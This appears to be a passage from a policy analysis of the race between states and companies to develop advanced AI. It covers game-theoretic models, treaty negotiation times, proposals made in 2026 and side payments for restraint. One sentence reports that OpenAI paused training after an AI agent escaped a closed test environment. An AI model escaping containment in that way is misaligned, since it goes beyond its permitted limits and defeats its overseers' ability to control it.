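Only the difference between *A* and *B* affects the incentive to accelerate. If AI made both countries richer by another 100, neither would have more reason to accelerate, because the country that came second would get the extra 100 too. In the two-state game, by contrast, a state gets *v* only by adopting. Explosive growth therefore makes restraint harder to the extent that a restraining state misses out on the gains. If copying and trade spread those gains, the effect is much smaller.

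Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, which ends the game and any chance of punishment. With the numbers above and a *c* of 14, suppose that before AGI arrives, mutual restraint earns each country 1 more per round than a race does, and accelerating alone earns 2 more. A grim trigger then sustains restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below about 58 percent. Cooperation could therefore hold for years and collapse when both sides think AGI is close.

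Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker result that even an enormous danger deters no one once a race is under way. A catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike, so a state faces the same loss whether it deploys its own AI or waits for its rival to do so, and that loss does not affect its decision. In the two-state game, this means assuming that a second adopter adds no further risk. A state whose rival has adopted then gets *v* − *c* by adopting and −*c* − *d* by restraining, so it always adopts, however large *c* is.

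Tan points out that the RAND model concerns the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's argument each side assumes the other will accelerate. The two results are compatible, because a stag hunt has both a good stable outcome and a bad one, and Tan describes states already in the bad one. Tan's argument also assumes that the second-place state gets almost nothing, which is far from certain.

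Rivals may still be able to stop partway if each can see whether the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a dangerous technology, and each can stop for good at any time. If each immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the yearly chance of disaster equals the percentage by which another year of development would raise its profits. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing course alone.

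Even quick detection can backfire if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, quick detection tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

In a later model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the top speed of development. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. Here, "pacing" means developing no faster than safety research allows. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes if the firms race:

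| Hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a constant hazard of 0.9 allows either outcome. If the stakes double, so that α is 4 and β is 2, the limits rise to 1 and 2, and the same hazard allows only racing. Faster safety research has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for profit-maximizing companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China. They also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a cheater can build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

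### When one state is ahead

Most of these models assume that rivals are equal, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a leader and a laggard. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Restraint is less reliable between bitter rivals when the laggard is capable. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader offers the laggard other technology in return for restraint. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

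In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a case that cannot arise in a game between equals, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In their two-state game, the leader would gain only 5 from adopting, so it holds back, while the laggard would gain 14 by overtaking the leader, so it adopts. The leader's payoff is then −14 and the laggard's is 4. A state that is ahead therefore cannot assume that its rival will hold back if it does.

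Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people see AI as more dangerous. They cite petitions by experts and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. This is better evidence of public opinion than of how governments weigh the risk against their rivalry. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

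### What the simple game leaves out

In the two-state game, *v* rises while *c* stays constant, but Katzke and Futerman expect them to rise together. They argue that AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

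If *c* is always 1.25 times *v* and *d* is still 4, a larger premium would make restraint easier. When *v* is 14, the states are in a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. When *v* is 25, each state holds back whatever the other does, because *c* is 31.25 and *v* + *d* is only 29. But if *c* is always 0.8 times *v*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma at every size of premium.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest for superintelligence and much weaker for the gradual automation of offices and factories, which could produce a large premium without such extreme dangers. States might therefore share an interest in stopping superintelligence while competing hard in gradual automation.

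States also act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. If *v* is 8 and the true *c* is 10, neither state wants to cheat on a partner that shows restraint. But a state that thinks *c* is only 7 would cheat. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly points out that a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it wrongly believes that the rival is about to gain the power to disarm it.

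Companies have different incentives from governments. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A company that caused a catastrophe could go bankrupt, but it could not pay for most of the damage. If it expected to gain 8 and bear only 3 of each *c*, it would prefer that everyone adopt, even though its government was in a stag hunt. A government that wanted to hold back would then have to control its own companies as well as trust its rival.

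With more states, a wider range of gains produces a prisoner's dilemma. If each adopter adds a loss of *c* for every state, including itself, *n* states are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever the gain from adopting, *v*, is between *c* and *n* × *c*. With five states and a *c* of 10, the range is 10 to 50. A gain of 25 made mutual adoption attractive to two states, but if all five adopted, each would end up with −25.

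Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect among companies that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

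## Whether agreements can be reached before the gap is too wide

Rivals that would both prefer to hold back on automation still need an agreement, and important agreements usually take years to negotiate. If only one side restrains automation during the talks, the income gap widens, and by the time the talks end, the side that is ahead may no longer want to sign.

### How long past agreements took

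Negotiations rarely have a clear starting date. The periods below begin with the first official talks or the first formal call for a treaty.

- The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A conference on ending tests opened in Geneva in October 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in August 1963, and it entered into force that October.
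- The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A United Nations group of experts first met in January 1982, states signed the protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly called for it in December 1961, states signed it in July 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970.
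- The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and lets inspectors into chemical plants. A working group in Geneva took it up in March 1980, states signed it in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

The table uses the formula for a fixed delay to show the gap ratio that would open over each period if two economies started level and one restrained automation throughout.

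| Treaty and stage | Years | 1 point | 5 points | 16 points | 28 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, signature | 4.8 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Test ban, in force | 4.9 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Montreal Protocol, signature | 5.7 | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Montreal Protocol, in force | 7.0 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, signature | 6.6 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
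| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force | 8.2 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Chemical weapons, signature | 12.8 | 1.14 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 36 |
| Chemical weapons, in force | 17.1 | 1.19 | 2.4 | 15 | 120 |

If automation adds one percentage point to annual growth, negotiating time hardly matters, because even after 17 years of talks an economy that holds back would be less than a fifth behind. At five points, the gap after a decade of talks is 1.6-fold, which a capable country could probably close later. The gap after a decade is 5-fold at 16 points and 16-fold at 28 points.

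The size of the gap depends heavily on the starting date, however. The final round of test ban talks began in Moscow in July 1963 and led to a signature in three weeks. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986 and took about nine months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took just under three years from the first American draft in August 1965, and the chemical weapons treaty took almost nine years from the American draft of April 1984. With a 16-point premium, counting from these later dates would give a gap at signature of 1.01-fold to 4-fold. The later dates are a fair measure for AI only if the earlier, slower work has already been done, and most of it has not.

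Ratification can also be slow. The chemical weapons treaty needed 65 ratifications, and at a 16-point premium the gap would have doubled between its signing and its entry into force. The test ban needed only three. The Montreal Protocol needed 11, from countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on computing power, since a few countries have most of the advanced chips.

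Statistical studies of negotiating time mostly cover trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. Freund and McDaniel (2016) found that American trade agreements took an average of about a year and a half from the start of talks to signature, and more than three and a half years to implementation. At a 16-point premium, a 1.8-fold gap opens in three and a half years. Trade deals are probably easier to reach than a limit on a technology that might decide who dominates whom, because trade partners can tolerate some cheating.

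These figures are too optimistic in one respect, because they include only talks that succeeded. The UN General Assembly called in 1993 for a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, but states have never got past preliminary discussions.

### Starting early

The table applies the full premium from the first day of talks. If an eight-year negotiation began five years before growth took off, only the last three years would open a large gap. The premium would also probably build gradually. If it rose steadily to 16 points over 15 years, a negotiation as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's would open a 1.4-fold gap instead of a 3.7-fold one.

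AI has so far had almost no measurable effect on productivity, so if talks began now, restraint would cost a country very little at first. States can also find it easier to give up something that none of them has yet. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed drafts in June 1966 and signed the treaty seven months later. Neither had a base on the Moon to dismantle, whereas AI companies already have products, customers and enormous spending commitments.

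A country can also keep automating while it negotiates. If both sides do so at the same pace, no gap opens between them. But the dangers they are negotiating about keep growing, and each side has more to give up by the time the talks end.

### Freezing first and negotiating afterwards

An interim freeze is a halt that both sides observe while they work on a permanent agreement. It stops or slows the widening of the gap. If a freeze cut the premium from 16 points to 4 for the 8.2 years that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took, the gap would be 1.4-fold instead of 3.7-fold.

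In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. Their pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within two weeks. An informal freeze can therefore start and end quickly, and an AI freeze might end with both sides holding a large stock of unused chips.

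A written freeze can be more durable, but the parties can still find ways around it. In 1972, after two and a half years of talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both then put more warheads on each missile, which the agreement did not limit.

A leader that froze alone would have less time. In Gan's model, a country six months ahead in AI has about a year before its rival catches up. None of the four treaties went from first talks to signature that quickly, so a leader that wanted to keep its lead would have to get its rival to freeze too.

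### Fear, and help from AI

Frightened governments can move much faster. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October governments had negotiated, signed and brought into force a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents.

But both agreements avoided the hardest issue. The accident convention only requires states to share information. The test ban left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and they went on testing underground for decades. States signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force. An AI disaster might produce a reporting agreement in six months, but a verified limit on AI capability has more in common with the chemical weapons treaty.

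AI could speed up some of the work by drafting and translating texts, looking for compromises that both sides might accept, and searching satellite images or data-centre records for signs of cheating. But it cannot make a parliament vote sooner. If AI had halved the time needed to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not the time needed to ratify it, the treaty would have taken 4.9 years instead of 8.2, and the gap at 16 points would have been 2.2-fold. Governments might also distrust an AI inspector that a rival had built, especially if they wanted the treaty because nobody could be sure what advanced AI would do.

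### Whether the leader would still sign

A growing lead could make the leader less willing to negotiate, since it has less to fear from its rival and more to lose by stopping. But a leader might be willing to sign a treaty that made its lead permanent, and the follower would then be the one to refuse. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to give up its bombs once an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have stopped its programme while the Americans still had their weapons.

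This gives both sides a reason to settle while the gap is small. A follower has a second reason, because Sytsma found that restrictions on the leader work less well once the gap has opened.

On the other hand, the leader may be the first to encounter the dangers. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both companies gave up time in a close race, but these are short delays by firms that intend to continue, so they are little evidence of what a government would do with a fivefold economic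 lead.

### Talks between governments in late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments confirmed this in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to cover methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

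In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that same week Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Neither government has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

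Governments have reached these kinds of agreement quickly before. None of them limits how fast either country develops or adopts AI, so they do nothing to stop a gap from opening. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

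- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers report risks and incidents
- independent experts check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting. The government has put this effort ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

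The plan was public by September 2026, so a compact agreed at the end of 2027 would have taken about 15 months. Even at a 16-point premium, the gap would reach only 1.2-fold in that time. A G20 declaration can be quick because it needs no ratification, but for the same reason it would not be legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

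### Limits proposed by AI companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

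OpenAI suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores, even though they show competitors how advanced its models are. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that it does not measure, much as the limit on missile launchers led to more warheads per missile.

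Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue despite such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best models did. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. If the premium therefore took 30 years instead of 15 to reach 16 points, the gap behind the capped economy after 8.2 years of talks would be 1.2-fold instead of 1.4-fold.

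Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He supports coordination with China on safety but would keep the restrictions on chip exports. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

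Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. Over the six generations Häggström uses, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, enough time for the final negotiations on the Montreal Protocol but not for its ratification as well. The waits would also have to cover rival companies abroad to work as an interim freeze.

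### A ban in American law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar described a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

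An American law could take effect without any foreign signature, which would avoid the slowest part of treaty-making. But unless China and others followed, it would be a unilateral pause, and the United States could soon lose its lead. The bill had not passed by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

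## Sharing the gains to make restraint cheaper

Economies that adopt advanced AI could use part of their extra output to pay others to hold back. These side payments could be money, goods or access that a state receives for joining or keeping an agreement. If adopters grew explosively, a tiny share of their output could make the economies that held back much richer than they would otherwise be. Whether governments would accept depends on what they want from AI and whether they trust the payer to keep paying.

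### When a state would accept

A state gains by restraining if:

payment + value of the risk it avoids > value of what it forgoes

Suppose a country expects AI to raise its yearly income by $20,000 per head, and would give up $8,000 of that to avoid the dangers its own adoption would add. It should agree to hold back for any yearly payment above $12,000 per head. The dangers that other countries create don't change this figure, because they remain whether it agrees or not. A small country surrounded by adopters might want nearly the full $20,000, because its own adoption would add little danger.

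There is also a limit to what one state would pay another to hold back. In the two-state game with a gain of 14 from adopting, both states adopt and each ends up with −6. If only one adopted, it would get 4 and the other would get −14, before any payment. The state that holds back would need more than 8 to do better than −6, and the adopter could pay anything less than 10 and still do better than −6. Any payment between 8 and 10 would therefore leave both better off than mutual adoption. If the gain from adopting were above 16, no payment would leave both better off.

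This assumes a payment is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer. But a dollar usually matters more to the poorer side, so a deal gets easier to reach as the payer gets richer.

An agreement can also make it more expensive for states to stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a scheme that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

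### What compensation would cost

Suppose world output is 100. Adopters produce 75 of it and grow at 30 percent a year for ten years, while restrainers produce 25 and grow at 2 percent. The adopters reach 1,034 and the restrainers 30.5. With 5 percent growth, the restrainers would have reached 40.7. To make up that difference, the adopters would have to transfer 10.2 in the tenth year, or about 1 percent of their output. To give the restrainers the income they would have had with 30 percent growth, the adopters would have to transfer 314, or about 30 percent of their output.

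The table shows the cost in the tenth year as a share of the adopters' output.

| Adopters' annual growth | Restrainers get the income of 5% growth | Restrainers keep a quarter of world income | Restrainers get the income of the adopters' growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 13% | 18% |
| 18% | 2.6% | 19% | 26% |
| 30% | 1.0% | 23% | 30% |

Modest compensation takes a smaller share of the adopters' output when they grow faster, because the bill depends only on the restrainers' own economy. The bill is 10.2 in every row, but adopters growing at 30 percent have more than eight times as much output to pay it from as those growing at 5 percent. The bill for full parity rises with the adopters' output and approaches one third of it, the ratio of the two starting sizes (25 to 75). Keeping the restrainers at a quarter of world income costs less than full parity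 because the payment also reduces the adopters' income.

At 30 percent growth, modest compensation costs the adopters at most 1.6 percent of their output in any year, and 0.2 percent after 20 years. But these figures depend heavily on the adopters' starting share of world output. If they began with only a quarter, modest compensation would cost them 9 percent of their output in the tenth year, and full parity would cost almost three times everything they produced.

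Adopters also have to reinvest part of their output. If they grew at 18 percent and invested as much as in Korinek and Suh's scenario, full parity would take 58 percent of the output they had left to consume, and modest compensation would take 6 percent.

Modest compensation does little to raise a country's rank. If both sides started with equal incomes per head, then after ten years at 30 percent growth the faster-growing side's income per head would be 8.4 times the other's with the payment and 11.3 times without it.

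Even 1 percent is more than most rich countries give now. The United Nations asks them to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, and only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### What adopters could share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. Adopters could also share AI's products, such as medicines, and give others a say in how they develop AI. These forms of sharing differ in how dependent they leave the recipient and how far they spread dangerous capabilities.

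| What adopters share | Recipient's dependence | Spread of dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Moderate: payments can stop, but recipients choose what to buy | Low, unless they buy chips |
| AI services over the internet | High: the provider can cut them off at once | Moderate: the provider can filter and monitor use |
| Rented computing power | High | Moderate: the provider can check what it runs |
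| Chips | Low once delivered | High |
| Medicines | Moderate: recipients need new supplies | Very low |
| Shares in AI companies | Moderate: the host government could seize them | Low |
| A say in decisions | Low, if it includes a binding veto | Low to moderate: members may learn how systems work |

Of the items on the list, chips leave a recipient the most independent but are also the most dangerous to share. Dennis and colleagues add that technology transfers can start a race if they bring a lagging state close enough to the leader that it thinks it could win.

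Providers could make access safer by offering narrow models for tasks such as health care, or general models one to three generations behind the best, as Justen (2024) suggests in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. They could also monitor use, filter answers, and limit how fast a model runs or how many copies run at once.

Sharing AI services makes sense only if the agreement limits AI development. If the agreement limits the use of AI, a recipient that automated its offices with those services would break it, so the adopters would have to share money or finished goods instead. AI services are also of little use to people who cannot get online, who make up about a third of the world's population according to Dennis and colleagues.

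### Arranging the money in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposes that AI companies promise now to donate a large part of any extreme profits they make later, meaning profits they could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. Signing early costs little because no company knows whether it will ever earn that much, and the promise may improve a company's public image.

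Suppose a clause required each company to pay out half of its profits above 1 percent of world output. In the 30 percent example, modest compensation in the tenth year comes to just under 1 percent of world output. A company would need profits of about 2.9 percent of world output to fund that alone. No company has ever earned even 1 percent, which today would be more than a trillion dollars a year.

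OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about a quarter of them. The non-profit may still become very rich, but OpenAI changed the terms long before any windfall arrived.

Governments could tax AI profits and pay the money into a multilateral fund. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. If half of the adopters' output went to owners of capital, a 2 percent stake in all of that capital would cover modest compensation in the tenth year, before any reinvestment. Full parity would take a 61 percent stake. Because payments from shares rise with the adopters' growth, nobody has to renegotiate them.

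### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol on CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals is the clearest case of a treaty in which some members pay others to comply. Few large developing countries joined at first because they wanted cheap refrigerators, which used CFCs. By one estimate, China and India alone would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. A ten-year grace period and a ban on trading the chemicals with non-members did not persuade these countries to join.

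In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have the same number of seats on the fund's governing committee, and a vote passes only with a majority in both groups.

The budgets listed by the Multilateral Fund for 1991 to 2026 add up to $6.2 billion, although this counts some unspent money more than once. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money. The Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set new contributions for the previous three years at $526 million.

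The treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). Many delegates said that the agreed $695 million did not reflect real needs (EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026)). Even this fund, then, has trouble getting rich members to pay what its own experts say is needed.

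Even so, the world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The treaty now also covers HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, and almost all members have met their first targets for reducing them. The fund has approved plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million each, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

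New contributions to the fund for 2027–2029 come to $120 million a year, or about a millionth of world output. The fund could achieve so much with so little money because refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, so it had to pay only for the switch. Nothing else does the work of advanced AI at a similar price, so a state that gave up the technology would want compensation for most of the lost output.

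### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles both sides of this exchange. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) directs the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, which include inspections, in 190 states (DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*).

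The IAEA's technical cooperation programme mostly provides training, equipment and expert advice, and it is cheap. The agency's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) puts the programme's resources at €135 million in 2024 and €1.1 billion over ten years. The programme supported 151 countries and territories that year, at an average of less than €1 million each. Members paid 95 percent of the target for its main fund, but 50 of the 177 paid nothing.

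Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complains that the IAEA spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and relies on extra contributions to fund technical help, though Iran was one of the 50 countries that paid nothing.

Sums like these cannot be the main reason why nearly all states do without nuclear weapons. Many have an ally with a nuclear arsenal, and others fear that if they built bombs, their neighbours would too. Technical help does little to reassure a state that feels threatened. According to Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025), IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned in September 2025 of a world with 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries, when even states that abide by the treaty were debating whether to acquire weapons.

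Sharing technology for peaceful use can also spread the capability that a treaty is meant to contain. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The problem is worse with AI, because a model that can design medicines may also be able to design pathogens, and a copied model is much easier to hide than a reactor.

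### Promises from a much richer payer

Payments for restraint have to continue for years while the payer's economy pulls further ahead. At first, recipients can respond to a missed payment by starting to automate. That threat is much weaker after ten years in which the payer's economy grows 30 percent a year and theirs grows 2 percent. Justen expects that the leading state could eventually break nearly any promise with little consequence to itself. If other states foresee this, they may refuse a deal that both sides would like to make. A payer that backs out could also leave recipients worse off than if they had never relied on the payments.

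One remedy is to pay in advance. In the example, modest compensation for all ten years totals 51, about two thirds of the adopters' initial annual output. A fund that earned 30 percent a year would need only 9.6 at the start, but it could earn that much only by investing in the adopting economies, whose governments could seize the fund's assets.

Justen also suggests small steps that each side can reverse. China, for example, might halt an AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This protects the side that halts its programme, but it would also let that side cheat more quickly.

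The small size of the payment helps somewhat. A government that breaks its promise saves only 1 percent of output, and it may want the recipients' cooperation on other matters. But the record on foreign aid suggests that low cost alone is not enough to make governments keep such promises.

### Security, status and threats

A higher income will not satisfy a government that fears domination. Justen therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Persuading China to stop developing advanced AI might require power-sharing, such as giving it a right to help decide how the United States uses its most capable systems. Without that, China might think it safer to attack American data centres than to accept money.

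Most countries have no realistic chance of leading in AI, so they would give up much less power than the two leaders by restraining its development. Security guarantees and defensive technology could address some of their remaining fears. Side payments therefore look more promising for persuading the many states that might otherwise host unregulated developers to join than for settling the rivalry between the two leaders.

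Payments can also give every state a reason to look as if it is about to build advanced AI, if the states that seem closest to doing so receive the most. The ozone fund ran into this problem in 1996, when China applied for money to convert one plant that made halons, another ozone-destroying chemical, while it was building others. The fund's committee eventually disallowed this kind of funding. A separate rule bars funding to close or convert plants built after a cut-off date in 1995. An AI agreement could copy both rules for data centres, or base payments on population and income, which a government cannot easily manipulate to get more money.

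### If everyone holds back

All these payments come out of the growth that automation produces. If every state forgoes automation completely, there is no dividend to share, so the agreement has to allow some.

It could permit certain uses of AI everywhere. If narrow tools and existing models gave every country 5 percent growth, the restrainers in the example would have the same income after ten years as they would with modest compensation, and nobody would have to pay them. But world output would be 163 instead of 1,064, and every member would know how much it could gain by cheating.

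Alternatively, members could license one developer and share what it produces. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project, set up by treaty, to develop advanced AI and distribute the benefits among its members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less exclusive body that would build or buy AI systems and supply them to people the market serves badly. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to balance wider access with safety, and warns that AI's current course could exclude billions of people from its benefits.

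A single developer would remove the race between members, but members would have to trust whoever controlled it. MAGIC would choose its researchers for expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and recruit them from many countries. Its computers would still have to be located somewhere, and the host government could seize them once the project had produced something decisive. Seizure would be harder if the data centres were spread over several countries so that no host could run the system alone.
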